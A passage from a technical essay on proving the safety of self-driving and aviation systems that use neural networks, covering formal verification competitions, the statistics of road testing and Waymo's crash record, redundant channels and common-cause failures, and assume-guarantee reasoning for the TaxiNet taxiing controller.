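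Two common remedies work here. One replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it, which keeps the bound in terms of the inputs. For z in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so y is at most (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2. The a and b terms cancel, leaving a bound of exactly 1. The other remedy splits the input set and bounds each piece separately. Halving both input ranges gives four boxes. When a and b are both in the lower half or both in the upper half, each ReLU is at most 0.5, so y is at most 1. In the other two boxes, one ReLU must be 0 and the other is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

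Halving each input range produces four boxes for a network with two inputs and 32 for one with five. This is impractical for even a modest colour photograph, which has 150,528 inputs. Tools for large networks therefore split on individual neurons, checking the active and inactive cases separately. They need to split only on neurons that can be active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. If the set is small, most neurons usually stay in one state.

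### ACAS Xu, a favourable case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether and how sharply to turn. Its designers computed a table with a score for each possible advisory in each situation. The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues then tried to verify these networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

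*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 45 of these small networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in six layers. The inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each output is the score of one advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

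The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It first ignores the link between each ReLU's input and output, then repairs violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Its running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The standard set has 186 questions, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. By 2025, three tools could answer all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so they were also useful for finding faults.

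Several features made ACAS Xu unusually suitable for formal verification. Every input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of five numbers, and anyone can check that the ranges match the words. With only five inputs, splitting the ranges is practical. The table also provides an independent standard, since the network's scores should roughly match the table's in every situation the table covers. Even so, the ten properties describe only parts of correct behaviour, and a network that satisfied all of them could still give bad advice in other situations.

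### What the competition results show

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verification tools on the same set of problems. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, won in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report these results for it on some of the problems:

| Network | Number of inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
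|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | up to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 11 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the set, with 138 million parameters, yet the tool answered every question about it. It left more than a third of the questions about the vision transformers unanswered, although they have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Size is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only one pixel vary, which probably fixes the state of most neurons. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the organisers had removed the easy transformer questions in advance.

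The traffic-sign row is the most worrying for carmakers. The three classifiers recognised 96.45%, 95.28% and 81.54% of German signs correctly, but in 43 of the 45 checks on these classifiers, the tool found a small change to the pixels that altered the answer.

Verification tools became more numerous in 2026 and may also have improved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 questions, with α,β-CROWN again in first place. The largest network was still VGG-16, which entered the competition in 2022. The published version of Alpamayo-1.5 has about 10 billion parameters, judging by its name, roughly 70 times as many as VGG-16.

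A safety case that cites a proof also relies on the program that produced it, and these programs have bugs. One of the 2025 problem sets consisted of 50 questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was probably a mistake. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. On the 200 CIFAR-100 questions, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19 questions. The reason may be that, for large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor should treat such a result as statistical evidence.

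Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many tools treat numbers as exact, but a computer rounds at every step. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they fixed the software used to check counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline results repeatable without settling which is right. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, raises another question of trust because its developers had an AI model write it over two months. The usual way to address doubts about a complicated prover is to have it output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

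### Why camera images are harder

To prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, an engineer would first have to define, in terms of pixel values, the set of all images that contain one. Nobody can write that definition, for the same reason that nobody can fully specify the task. The inputs of ACAS Xu already describe the situation, whereas a pedestrian detector has to infer it from a camera image.

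Researchers therefore verify the network's behaviour on a set of images that they can define exactly. They take one labelled photo x₀ and all images whose pixel values each differ from it by at most a small amount ε, and check whether the network gives the same answer for all of them. This property is called local robustness, and most of the image questions in the competition are versions of it. For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, so a person could not tell the images in the set apart. If the pedestrian takes one step sideways, many pixels change by far more than ε and the new image lies outside the set, as does a photo of the same street at dusk.

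Robustness also does not mean that the answer is right. A detector that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. The vision transformers have a milder form of this problem. They classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly, and the 125 proofs do not correct the errors on the rest.

Robustness on single images also does not establish that a car is safe on the road. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in every frame despite any small changes to the pixels, but always places her two metres too far away. It would pass a test of whether it recognises her, yet the car would aim to stop two metres too far forward. Another detector might lose a van for one frame because of slight noise. It would fail the robustness test, but the tracker would bridge the gap and the car would brake normally. Whether an error matters depends on how the planner and brakes respond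 to it, which a contract between the components would have to state. In their report on the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, Sasaki and colleagues similarly distinguish VNN-COMP, which examines networks in isolation, from their own category, which examines the closed-loop behaviour of systems that contain them.

Some of the competition problems come closer to what a vehicle needs. The reduced YOLO detector must keep at least one box on the same object whatever the noise, a task more like finding a pedestrian than naming the subject of a photo. To make the problem manageable, its designers replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network and shrank the images to 52 by 52 pixels. Another set, MetaRoom, replaces arbitrary noise with movements of an indoor robot's camera. A tool called PyRAT answered all 100 questions in this set, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

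The most ambitious approach works around the missing definition by adding a second network that generates images. In one such problem, the controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces an image that the camera might capture. Together, the generator and controller form one network with four inputs, two of which are physical quantities, like the inputs of ACAS Xu. Six of the seven tools in 2025 answered all 60 questions about this network, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from inputs within the stated ranges. They do not apply if real runways look different, for instance because of a wet surface or a shadow that the generator never learned to produce. Engineers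 can only find out how often that happens by comparing generated images with real ones.

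## How much can testing show, and does a second channel reduce the burden?

Developers can also test the whole car by driving it and counting how often it fails. They do not need to define a pedestrian in pixels or know what the network computes, since a collision is easy to recognise. But the safer the car is, the more miles they must drive to show how safe it is.

### The failure-free bound

Suppose a car has dangerous failures at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and one failure does not make another more likely. The probability of driving n miles without any is then

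e^(−λn)

If a developer's cars have driven n miles without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate λ is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance. Setting that chance, e^(−λn), equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million miles without a failure therefore support a claim of at most three failures per million miles.

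Supporting a claim of at most one death per 100 million miles requires driving 300 million miles without a death. This would show only that the car is about as safe as a human driver, since *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US rate as 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Using a rate of 1.09, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that 275 million miles would be needed. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires far more driving. The relative error of a count of k events is about 1.96/√k, so testing would have to record 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the 1.09 rate.

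Aircraft makers face a much stricter target. A failure that could destroy the aircraft may occur at most once in a billion (10⁹) flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. Ten thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 82 years to fly that many hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish such rates.

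Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian inference, which updates a starting belief about the failure rate as evidence arrives. If an assessor starts with no preference among the possible rates, then after t hours without a failure the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To be 99% sure that it will, the assessor needs 99,000 failure-free hours first.

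Both 1993 papers dealt with conventional software, where confidence comes mostly from the development process and testing adds to it. Much of that process does not apply to a neural network, so the safety argument for a mixed system has to rely more on road testing.

### What Waymo's miles have settled

Waymo, a US company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis and has published far more mileage data than its competitors. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to figures that Waymo (2026) released on 24 September. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas. It takes the human rates from police reports and weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human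 injury rate to account for the injury crashes that people do not report, about 32% of the total. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

The counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's count.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
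|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The reduction differs by type of crash. There were 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 2 involving a single vehicle, compared with an expected 72. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by Waymo's own researchers, is the closest peer-reviewed source for these figures. It covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections. For intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, the 95% interval for the reduction was 76% to 98%. None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically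 significant increase.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, compares 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. In those years companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, whereas people rarely report a scratched bumper to the police. To make the counts comparable, the researchers read the description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, which is 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), based on 14 crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the injury ratio regardless of driving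 skill.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while that of Teoh and colleagues is only 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from geography. Dense districts generally have higher crash rates. Waymo weights its benchmark by how far its cars drive in each district, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's approach seems fairer because it compares its cars with people driving in the same places. But even in the least favourable pairing, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 against the lower benchmark of 1.27, its cars have about half the human rate.

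Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Against the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody has a good figure for how far they drive.

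Waymo's driving record cannot yet show whether its cars reduce deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has driven too few miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but the human drivers in their data had 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a car only as safe as the average driver would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

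The longer record helps more, though less than its size suggests. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most about three of its known crashes were fatal. With zero or one fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate over 271.3 million miles would be 1.1 or 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 2.2. With two or three, the limit would be 2.3 or 2.9, and chance alone could explain why Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate.

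The record is strong evidence of fewer injury crashes on the streets and in the cities it covers. It also shows fewer serious ones, although the size of that reduction is uncertain. It covers the complete system, including its maps, model-based components and remote staff, and provides very little evidence about any one network. It also does not show that the remaining failures are spread evenly. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Infobae's report that aggregate figures can obscure unusual cases. For example, a detector that always missed people in one rare type of clothing would barely change an average over 271 million miles.

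### When the software, the city or the world changes

The formula 3/n counts miles driven by one system in one environment. Developers change both all the time.

Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If each software release stayed on the road for a month (an assumption for illustration), it would collect about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would only support an upper limit of 18 deaths per 100 million miles. To claim a lower rate, the developer has to argue that the new release is at least as safe as the old one. That is hard to show for a retrained network, because fixing one missed detection can introduce another.

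Waymo's results give some reassurance here. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% in the latest data, although the benchmarks differ somewhat. The software and the service area changed a great deal in between, and it is probably not the case that large gains or losses cancelled out. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 figure is based on 16 crashes, and the difference could easily be chance.

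A new city brings new junctions, signs and driving habits. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues counted two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles, a rate 3% higher than that of human drivers. This count is too small to be informative. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Some news reports nonetheless presented the result as an exception to the good results elsewhere. By June 2026 the cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and injury crashes there were 84% below Waymo's benchmark. Assessors most need evidence during the first months in a city, when the cars have driven too few miles to provide it. Waymo also points out that none of its current cities gets appreciable snow, so its record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

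Simulated miles are cheap, and a developer can fill them with braking vans and pedestrians stepping off the kerb. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would give an upper limit of 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, but only for failures that the simulator can reproduce. Real failures fall into two groups:

λ = λ(causes in the simulator) + λ(causes missing from it)

More simulation lowers the bound on the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If nobody has modelled a wheelchair user under a blanket, only driving on real roads can reveal that the detector misses one. Even for the causes it includes, a simulator has to produce images that affect the network as real ones do. Developers can test this by recreating real incidents in simulation and checking whether the car makes the same mistakes.

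### Getting more from fewer miles

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a developer can measure an injury rate much sooner. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives US figures for 2018 of 78 injuries and 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 69 injuries for each death. If automated cars had the same ratio, a developer could estimate their death rate from their injury rate, using about one sixty-ninth of the test miles.

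The proportion of injury crashes that are serious or fatal can change. In Waymo's data, it was about 6% for the crashes expected of human drivers (58 of 1,024) and less than 2% for Waymo's cars (3 of 183). Predicting serious crashes from all injury crashes would therefore have overstated their number, but for a different design it could understate it. Suppose a car brakes more promptly than people do, which prevents many minor collisions, but its detector sometimes fails to recognise an overturned lorry on a fast road. Its injury rate might be very low for years before the first such crash. Near misses and hard braking are more frequent than injury crashes, but their link to deaths is weaker.

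The other approach is to count evidence from before the road test, such as design reviews, formal proofs and laboratory tests. Ordinary Bayesian inference can do this, but it requires a starting belief that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, and the invented details can make the result too optimistic. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method assumes the least favourable belief that fits this statement.

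In a simple case, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than some larger limit p. The least favourable belief places all of θ exactly at ε, and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

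θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Let p be one death per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. An assessor who starts with θ at 90% reaches 95% confidence after 83 million miles without a death, compared with 300 million under the rule of three. With θ at 50%, the assessor needs 327 million miles, so moderate earlier evidence does not reduce the testing needed under this method.

The result then depends on what justifies the 90%. For the stop-point module, a proof of the formula and a record of careful development might be enough. For the detector, robustness proofs and test scores are probably too narrow. Like the rule of three, the method also assumes a constant failure rate in unchanging conditions. Researchers have extended it to systems and environments that change, but the result still depends on how well the assessor can describe the change.

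### Multiplying two channels

Redundancy seems to offer a way around these numbers. If a car has two separate channels, either of which can prevent a collision by itself, then a dangerous failure requires both to fail at once. By the rule of three, showing that one channel fails at most once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) takes 30,000 clean hours, which a modest test fleet can manage. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

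10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

A direct test of this figure would take 300 million clean hours.

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, bases its case for self-driving on this argument. Its True Redundancy design has one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and the company says each can support driving by itself. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye considered a majority vote among several sensing systems. They argued that to reach an error probability of 10⁻⁹, a developer could test each system separately on roughly 10⁵ examples instead of testing the whole on 10⁹.

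A small share of common failures spoils the multiplication. Let β be the share of each channel's failures that strike both channels together, and p the probability that one channel fails in an hour. Then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 10⁻⁴, the formula gives:

| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail, per hour |
|---|---|
| none | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
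| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |

If 1% of failures are shared, the pair fails 100 times as often as the multiplication predicts, but still only a hundredth as often as one channel, so redundancy remains well worth having. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from common causes, however, and improving the channels in other respects hardly reduces it. Counting by the hour also overstates the independent part of the risk. If each failure lasts only a second, two independent failures will overlap far less often than once in 10⁸ hours, while common causes will still produce one joint failure every million hours.

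A developer could try to show by testing that β, the fraction of one channel's failures that the other shares, is small. If one channel fails k times and the other shares none of those failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/k for β. Showing that β is below 1% therefore takes 300 failures, or three million hours of testing at 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000 failures and 300 million hours, as long as testing the pair directly. Testing the channels separately saves time only if the developer assumes something about β that the tests cannot check. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant software in 1993.

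The Mobileye researchers did allow for some dependence. They require the probability of a joint failure to be at most c times the product of the separate probabilities, for some modest constant c. In the 1% example, c is already 100. If the developer improves both channels to 10⁻⁵ and the proportion of shared failures stays at 1%, c rises to 1,000. Keeping c at the same value therefore becomes a much stricter requirement as the channels improve.

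They also gave a physical reason to expect a small c. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera in fog tends to miss objects, whereas lidar tends to report ghosts, which are droplet reflections that look like obstacles. They count misses and ghosts as different kinds of error, so fog need not produce the same error in both. This is a fair point about misses, but if the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it also brakes for the false alarms of both. Two channels that each brake for a ghost once in 100 hours will together do so about once in 50, and sudden braking risks a collision from behind. Requiring both channels to agree before braking reduces false alarms but increases misses, so a designer also has to decide which channel prevails when they differ.

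### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, each using radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

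Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, a figure worked back from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson reported. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed. The programmers had not copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were harder, and different people made mistakes in those parts.

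Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained why this should happen. Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately developed program fails on input x, which measures how hard that input is. The probability that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

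The first term is the independent result. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same formula applies to two perception channels. Suppose one driving hour in a hundred is hard, for instance because of low sun on a wet road. Each channel has a 1% chance of a dangerous failure in a hard hour and no chance of one in an easy hour. Each channel then fails at an average rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per hour. Both fail together at 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same rate as if they shared 1% of their failures. Yet the two channels fail independently within any hard hour, and an engineer searching the design for a shared part or bug would not find one.

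### Do different networks make different mistakes?

A developer can give two networks different architectures and different random starting weights. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measured how much this helps in *Beyond accuracy*, using a score that they call error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two classifiers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is what their accuracies would produce if their errors were independent. For two networks with the same error rate p, the definition implies

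P(both wrong) = p² + κp(1 − p)

When errors are rare, κ therefore plays the same role as the shared fraction β. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers with quite different architectures were remarkably consistent in their errors, with κ far above the 0.01 in the example. Consistency between the networks and human observers was only slightly above chance.

Changing the training helps more than changing the architecture. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, found that the errors of two networks became less correlated as their training methods and data diverged. In the best case, two classifiers that were each about 76.5% accurate reached 83.4% when combined. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 5.5% of images. The combination got 16.6% wrong, though in some of those cases one network was right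 and the combination picked the other's answer.

More accurate networks may also make more similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Answering questions is very different from detecting pedestrians, and the 60% figure does not measure how often both models are wrong. None of these studies measured failures as rare as one in 10,000 hours. Still, they give no support to a safety case that treats two networks as independent because different teams trained them.

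Two perception networks in a car usually have more in common than two classifiers in a laboratory. They may share a map, a power supply and a computer, and the labels for both may follow the same instructions. Separate sensors protect against glare or a dirty lens, but if the instructions define "pedestrian" in a way that leaves out people on mobility scooters, both networks may still learn to ignore them.

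### Pairing a network with a model-based channel

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the theory to channels that work in different ways. Each channel now has its own measure of difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂, and the probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both channels, and the pair then fails together more often than it would if the failures were independent. If the inputs that are hard for one channel are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are less frequent than under independence. Suppose that a camera network fails only in low sun and a lidar channel only in heavy spray. They would fail together only if both conditions occurred at once.

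The best argument for pairing a learned channel with a model-based one is that the two should fail on different inputs. When Autoware's emergency braking module works from raw lidar points, it does not need to classify objects, so a strange costume or a van with mirrored doors should not affect it the way it affects a trained detector. The results of Geirhos and colleagues are consistent with this, since people recognise objects differently from the networks and made largely different errors.

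The two channels can still fail in the same situations. The network may miss a person lying on the road after falling off a motorcycle, because most pedestrians in the training images look different. The model-based channel may miss the same person because it has to discard points close to the ground to avoid braking for the road surface. Mirrored doors may deflect the laser pulses and also cause the network to make errors. Both channels also depend on the car's brakes, and often on a single estimate of where the car is heading.

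*The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, by Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, proposes a similar pairing for landing aircraft in poor visibility. Neural networks detect runway lights, surfaces and markers using their own sensors. A comparator then checks the detections against a stored layout of the airport and against the aircraft's conventional vision system. Gaps in the training images cannot affect the stored layout, although it can be out of date. Even two very different algorithms may depend on the same hardware, and Forsberg and colleagues warn that placing several functions on one chip makes their common failures harder to analyse.

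A developer could measure how diverse such a pair is in practice by replaying recorded drives, collecting 300 cases in which the network missed an obstacle, and checking how many the lidar rule would also have missed. If the rule caught all 300, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it would miss less than 1% of the obstacles the network misses in that way. Brief misses are common enough that a fleet could collect 300 quickly. Misses that last long enough to cause a collision are much rarer, and the lidar rule could miss a higher share of them because they tend to come from the hardest scenes.

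## Can the safety of the whole be proved from guarantees about the parts?

Road testing needs so many miles partly because it treats the car as a single object. Engineers can also split the safety claim at the boundary between the model-based and the learned parts, prove what they can about the first, and work out what the second would have to do. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. In its simplest form it has two premises:

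1. The model-based part keeps the system safe as long as assumption A holds.
2. The learned part satisfies A.

If both are true, the whole system is safe.

For the car behind the braking van, A could be that perception never places the van more than half a metre too far ahead and never overestimates its speed by more than 0.5 metres per second. If the van travels at up to 10 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the speed error shifts the van's predicted stopping point by at most 2.05 metres, and the position error by at most another 0.5. The planner's 5-metre margin covers both errors, so an engineer can prove that the car plans to stop at least 2.4 metres short of the van, without knowing anything about the network that produced the estimates.

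The first premise on its own is Sifakis and Harel's relative correctness. They left open what "correct" means for a network. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a network is correct enough if it satisfies A, which engineers can sometimes calculate from the safety requirement.

### What TaxiNet has to get right

TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It uses images from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates what the network has to do to keep the aircraft within those limits.

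They first reduced the problem to a small number of cases. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is to the left, in the middle or to the right, with the boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line. It points left, straight or right, with the boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. That makes nine cells. The controller reads the estimated cell and issues one of three commands:

| Command | Estimates that trigger it |
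|---|---|
| Turn right | left and straight; left and pointing left; middle and pointing left |
| Turn left | right and straight; right and pointing right; middle and pointing right |
| Go straight | middle and straight; left and pointing right; right and pointing left |

In the model of the aircraft's motion, a turn changes the heading by one cell, and the aircraft then moves one position in the direction it points. It breaks a limit if it moves or turns beyond the last cell. The combined model of controller and motion has 99 states because it also records the current stage of the cycle.

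The analysis begins with perfect perception. The researchers found no violations in that case, so any that appear later must come from wrong estimates. They then let the estimates take any value at all, and a program marked every state in which the aircraft breaks a limit. The program works backwards from these states and also marks any state from which the network could no longer prevent a violation. The sequences of estimates that avoid all marked states form the weakest assumption, which has the property

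the system with network N is safe ⇔ N satisfies A

"Weakest" means that A demands nothing beyond what safety requires.

Suppose the aircraft is to the right and pointing right. If it goes straight, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns right, its heading exceeds 35 degrees. Only a left turn is safe, and three of the nine possible estimates trigger one. When the true position is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right and the true heading is 11.7 to 35 degrees to the right, the network must therefore output "right and pointing right", "right and straight" or "middle and pointing right". Two of these estimates are wrong but harmless, because they also trigger a left turn. The network could even estimate the position of an aircraft 7 metres to the right as 0 metres, as long as the estimated heading falls in the correct cell.

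In other positions, more of the nine answers are safe. Six are safe when the aircraft is to the right and pointing straight, and all nine are safe when it is in the middle and pointing straight, since it can then recover from one wrong command. An ordinary accuracy test would count most of these answers as errors. The researchers' industry partner uses such requirements to help define what the network must do, which partly addresses the lack of a specification. These requirements are slightly stricter than A, so a network that met all of them would also satisfy A.

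These requirements refer to the true position, which the system cannot access during operation. The researchers therefore calculated a second version of A that refers only to the estimates. It has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and motion. With 101 positions instead of three, the calculation reduced 92,709 states to 301 in about 82 seconds.

The published code shows why so few states are enough. The aircraft can reach seven of the nine cells, and each of the seven states stands for one of them. The starting cell is known, each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next cell, so the small model can calculate the aircraft's position from its steering commands by dead reckoning. It rejects an estimate if the resulting command would be unsafe at that position. The calculation is only as reliable as the motion model. A gust or a slippery patch could move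 the aircraft into a different cell from the calculated one, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

TaxiNet also suits the method unusually well because it outputs two physical quantities. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, outputs a variable-length list of objects, and the "true state" it should report depends on what counts as a pedestrian, so the problem of definition arises again.

### The premise that nobody can prove

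The second premise is that the camera and the network together satisfy A. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove this formally. As with other camera networks, the proof would have to cover every picture the camera could take from each position, in any light, and nobody can define that set mathematically.

Engineers can still use the requirement A as a test target. They take an image with a known true position, run the network on it, and check whether A permits the answer. This measures the errors that matter for safety better than plain accuracy does, but it covers only the images sampled.

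A can also serve as a monitor that blocks any estimate that would violate it. The second premise then holds by construction, however bad the network is, and only the motion model remains in doubt. The researchers confirmed with a separate tool that the monitored system never broke either limit in their model. But for both versions of the network they examined, the probability that the monitor would have interrupted the system approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. When interrupted, the system needs a safe response, such as switching to a fallback controller. Stopping is usually an option for a taxiing aircraft, but not for a car on a motorway.

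### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption comes from the safety requirement alone and involves no data about the network, so it may demand more than any real network can deliver. A perception contract also takes account of the errors that the network actually makes. For each true state x, the contract gives a set M(x) of estimates that the network may return, for example every distance within 30 metres of the true one. It has to meet two conditions, which correspond to the two premises:

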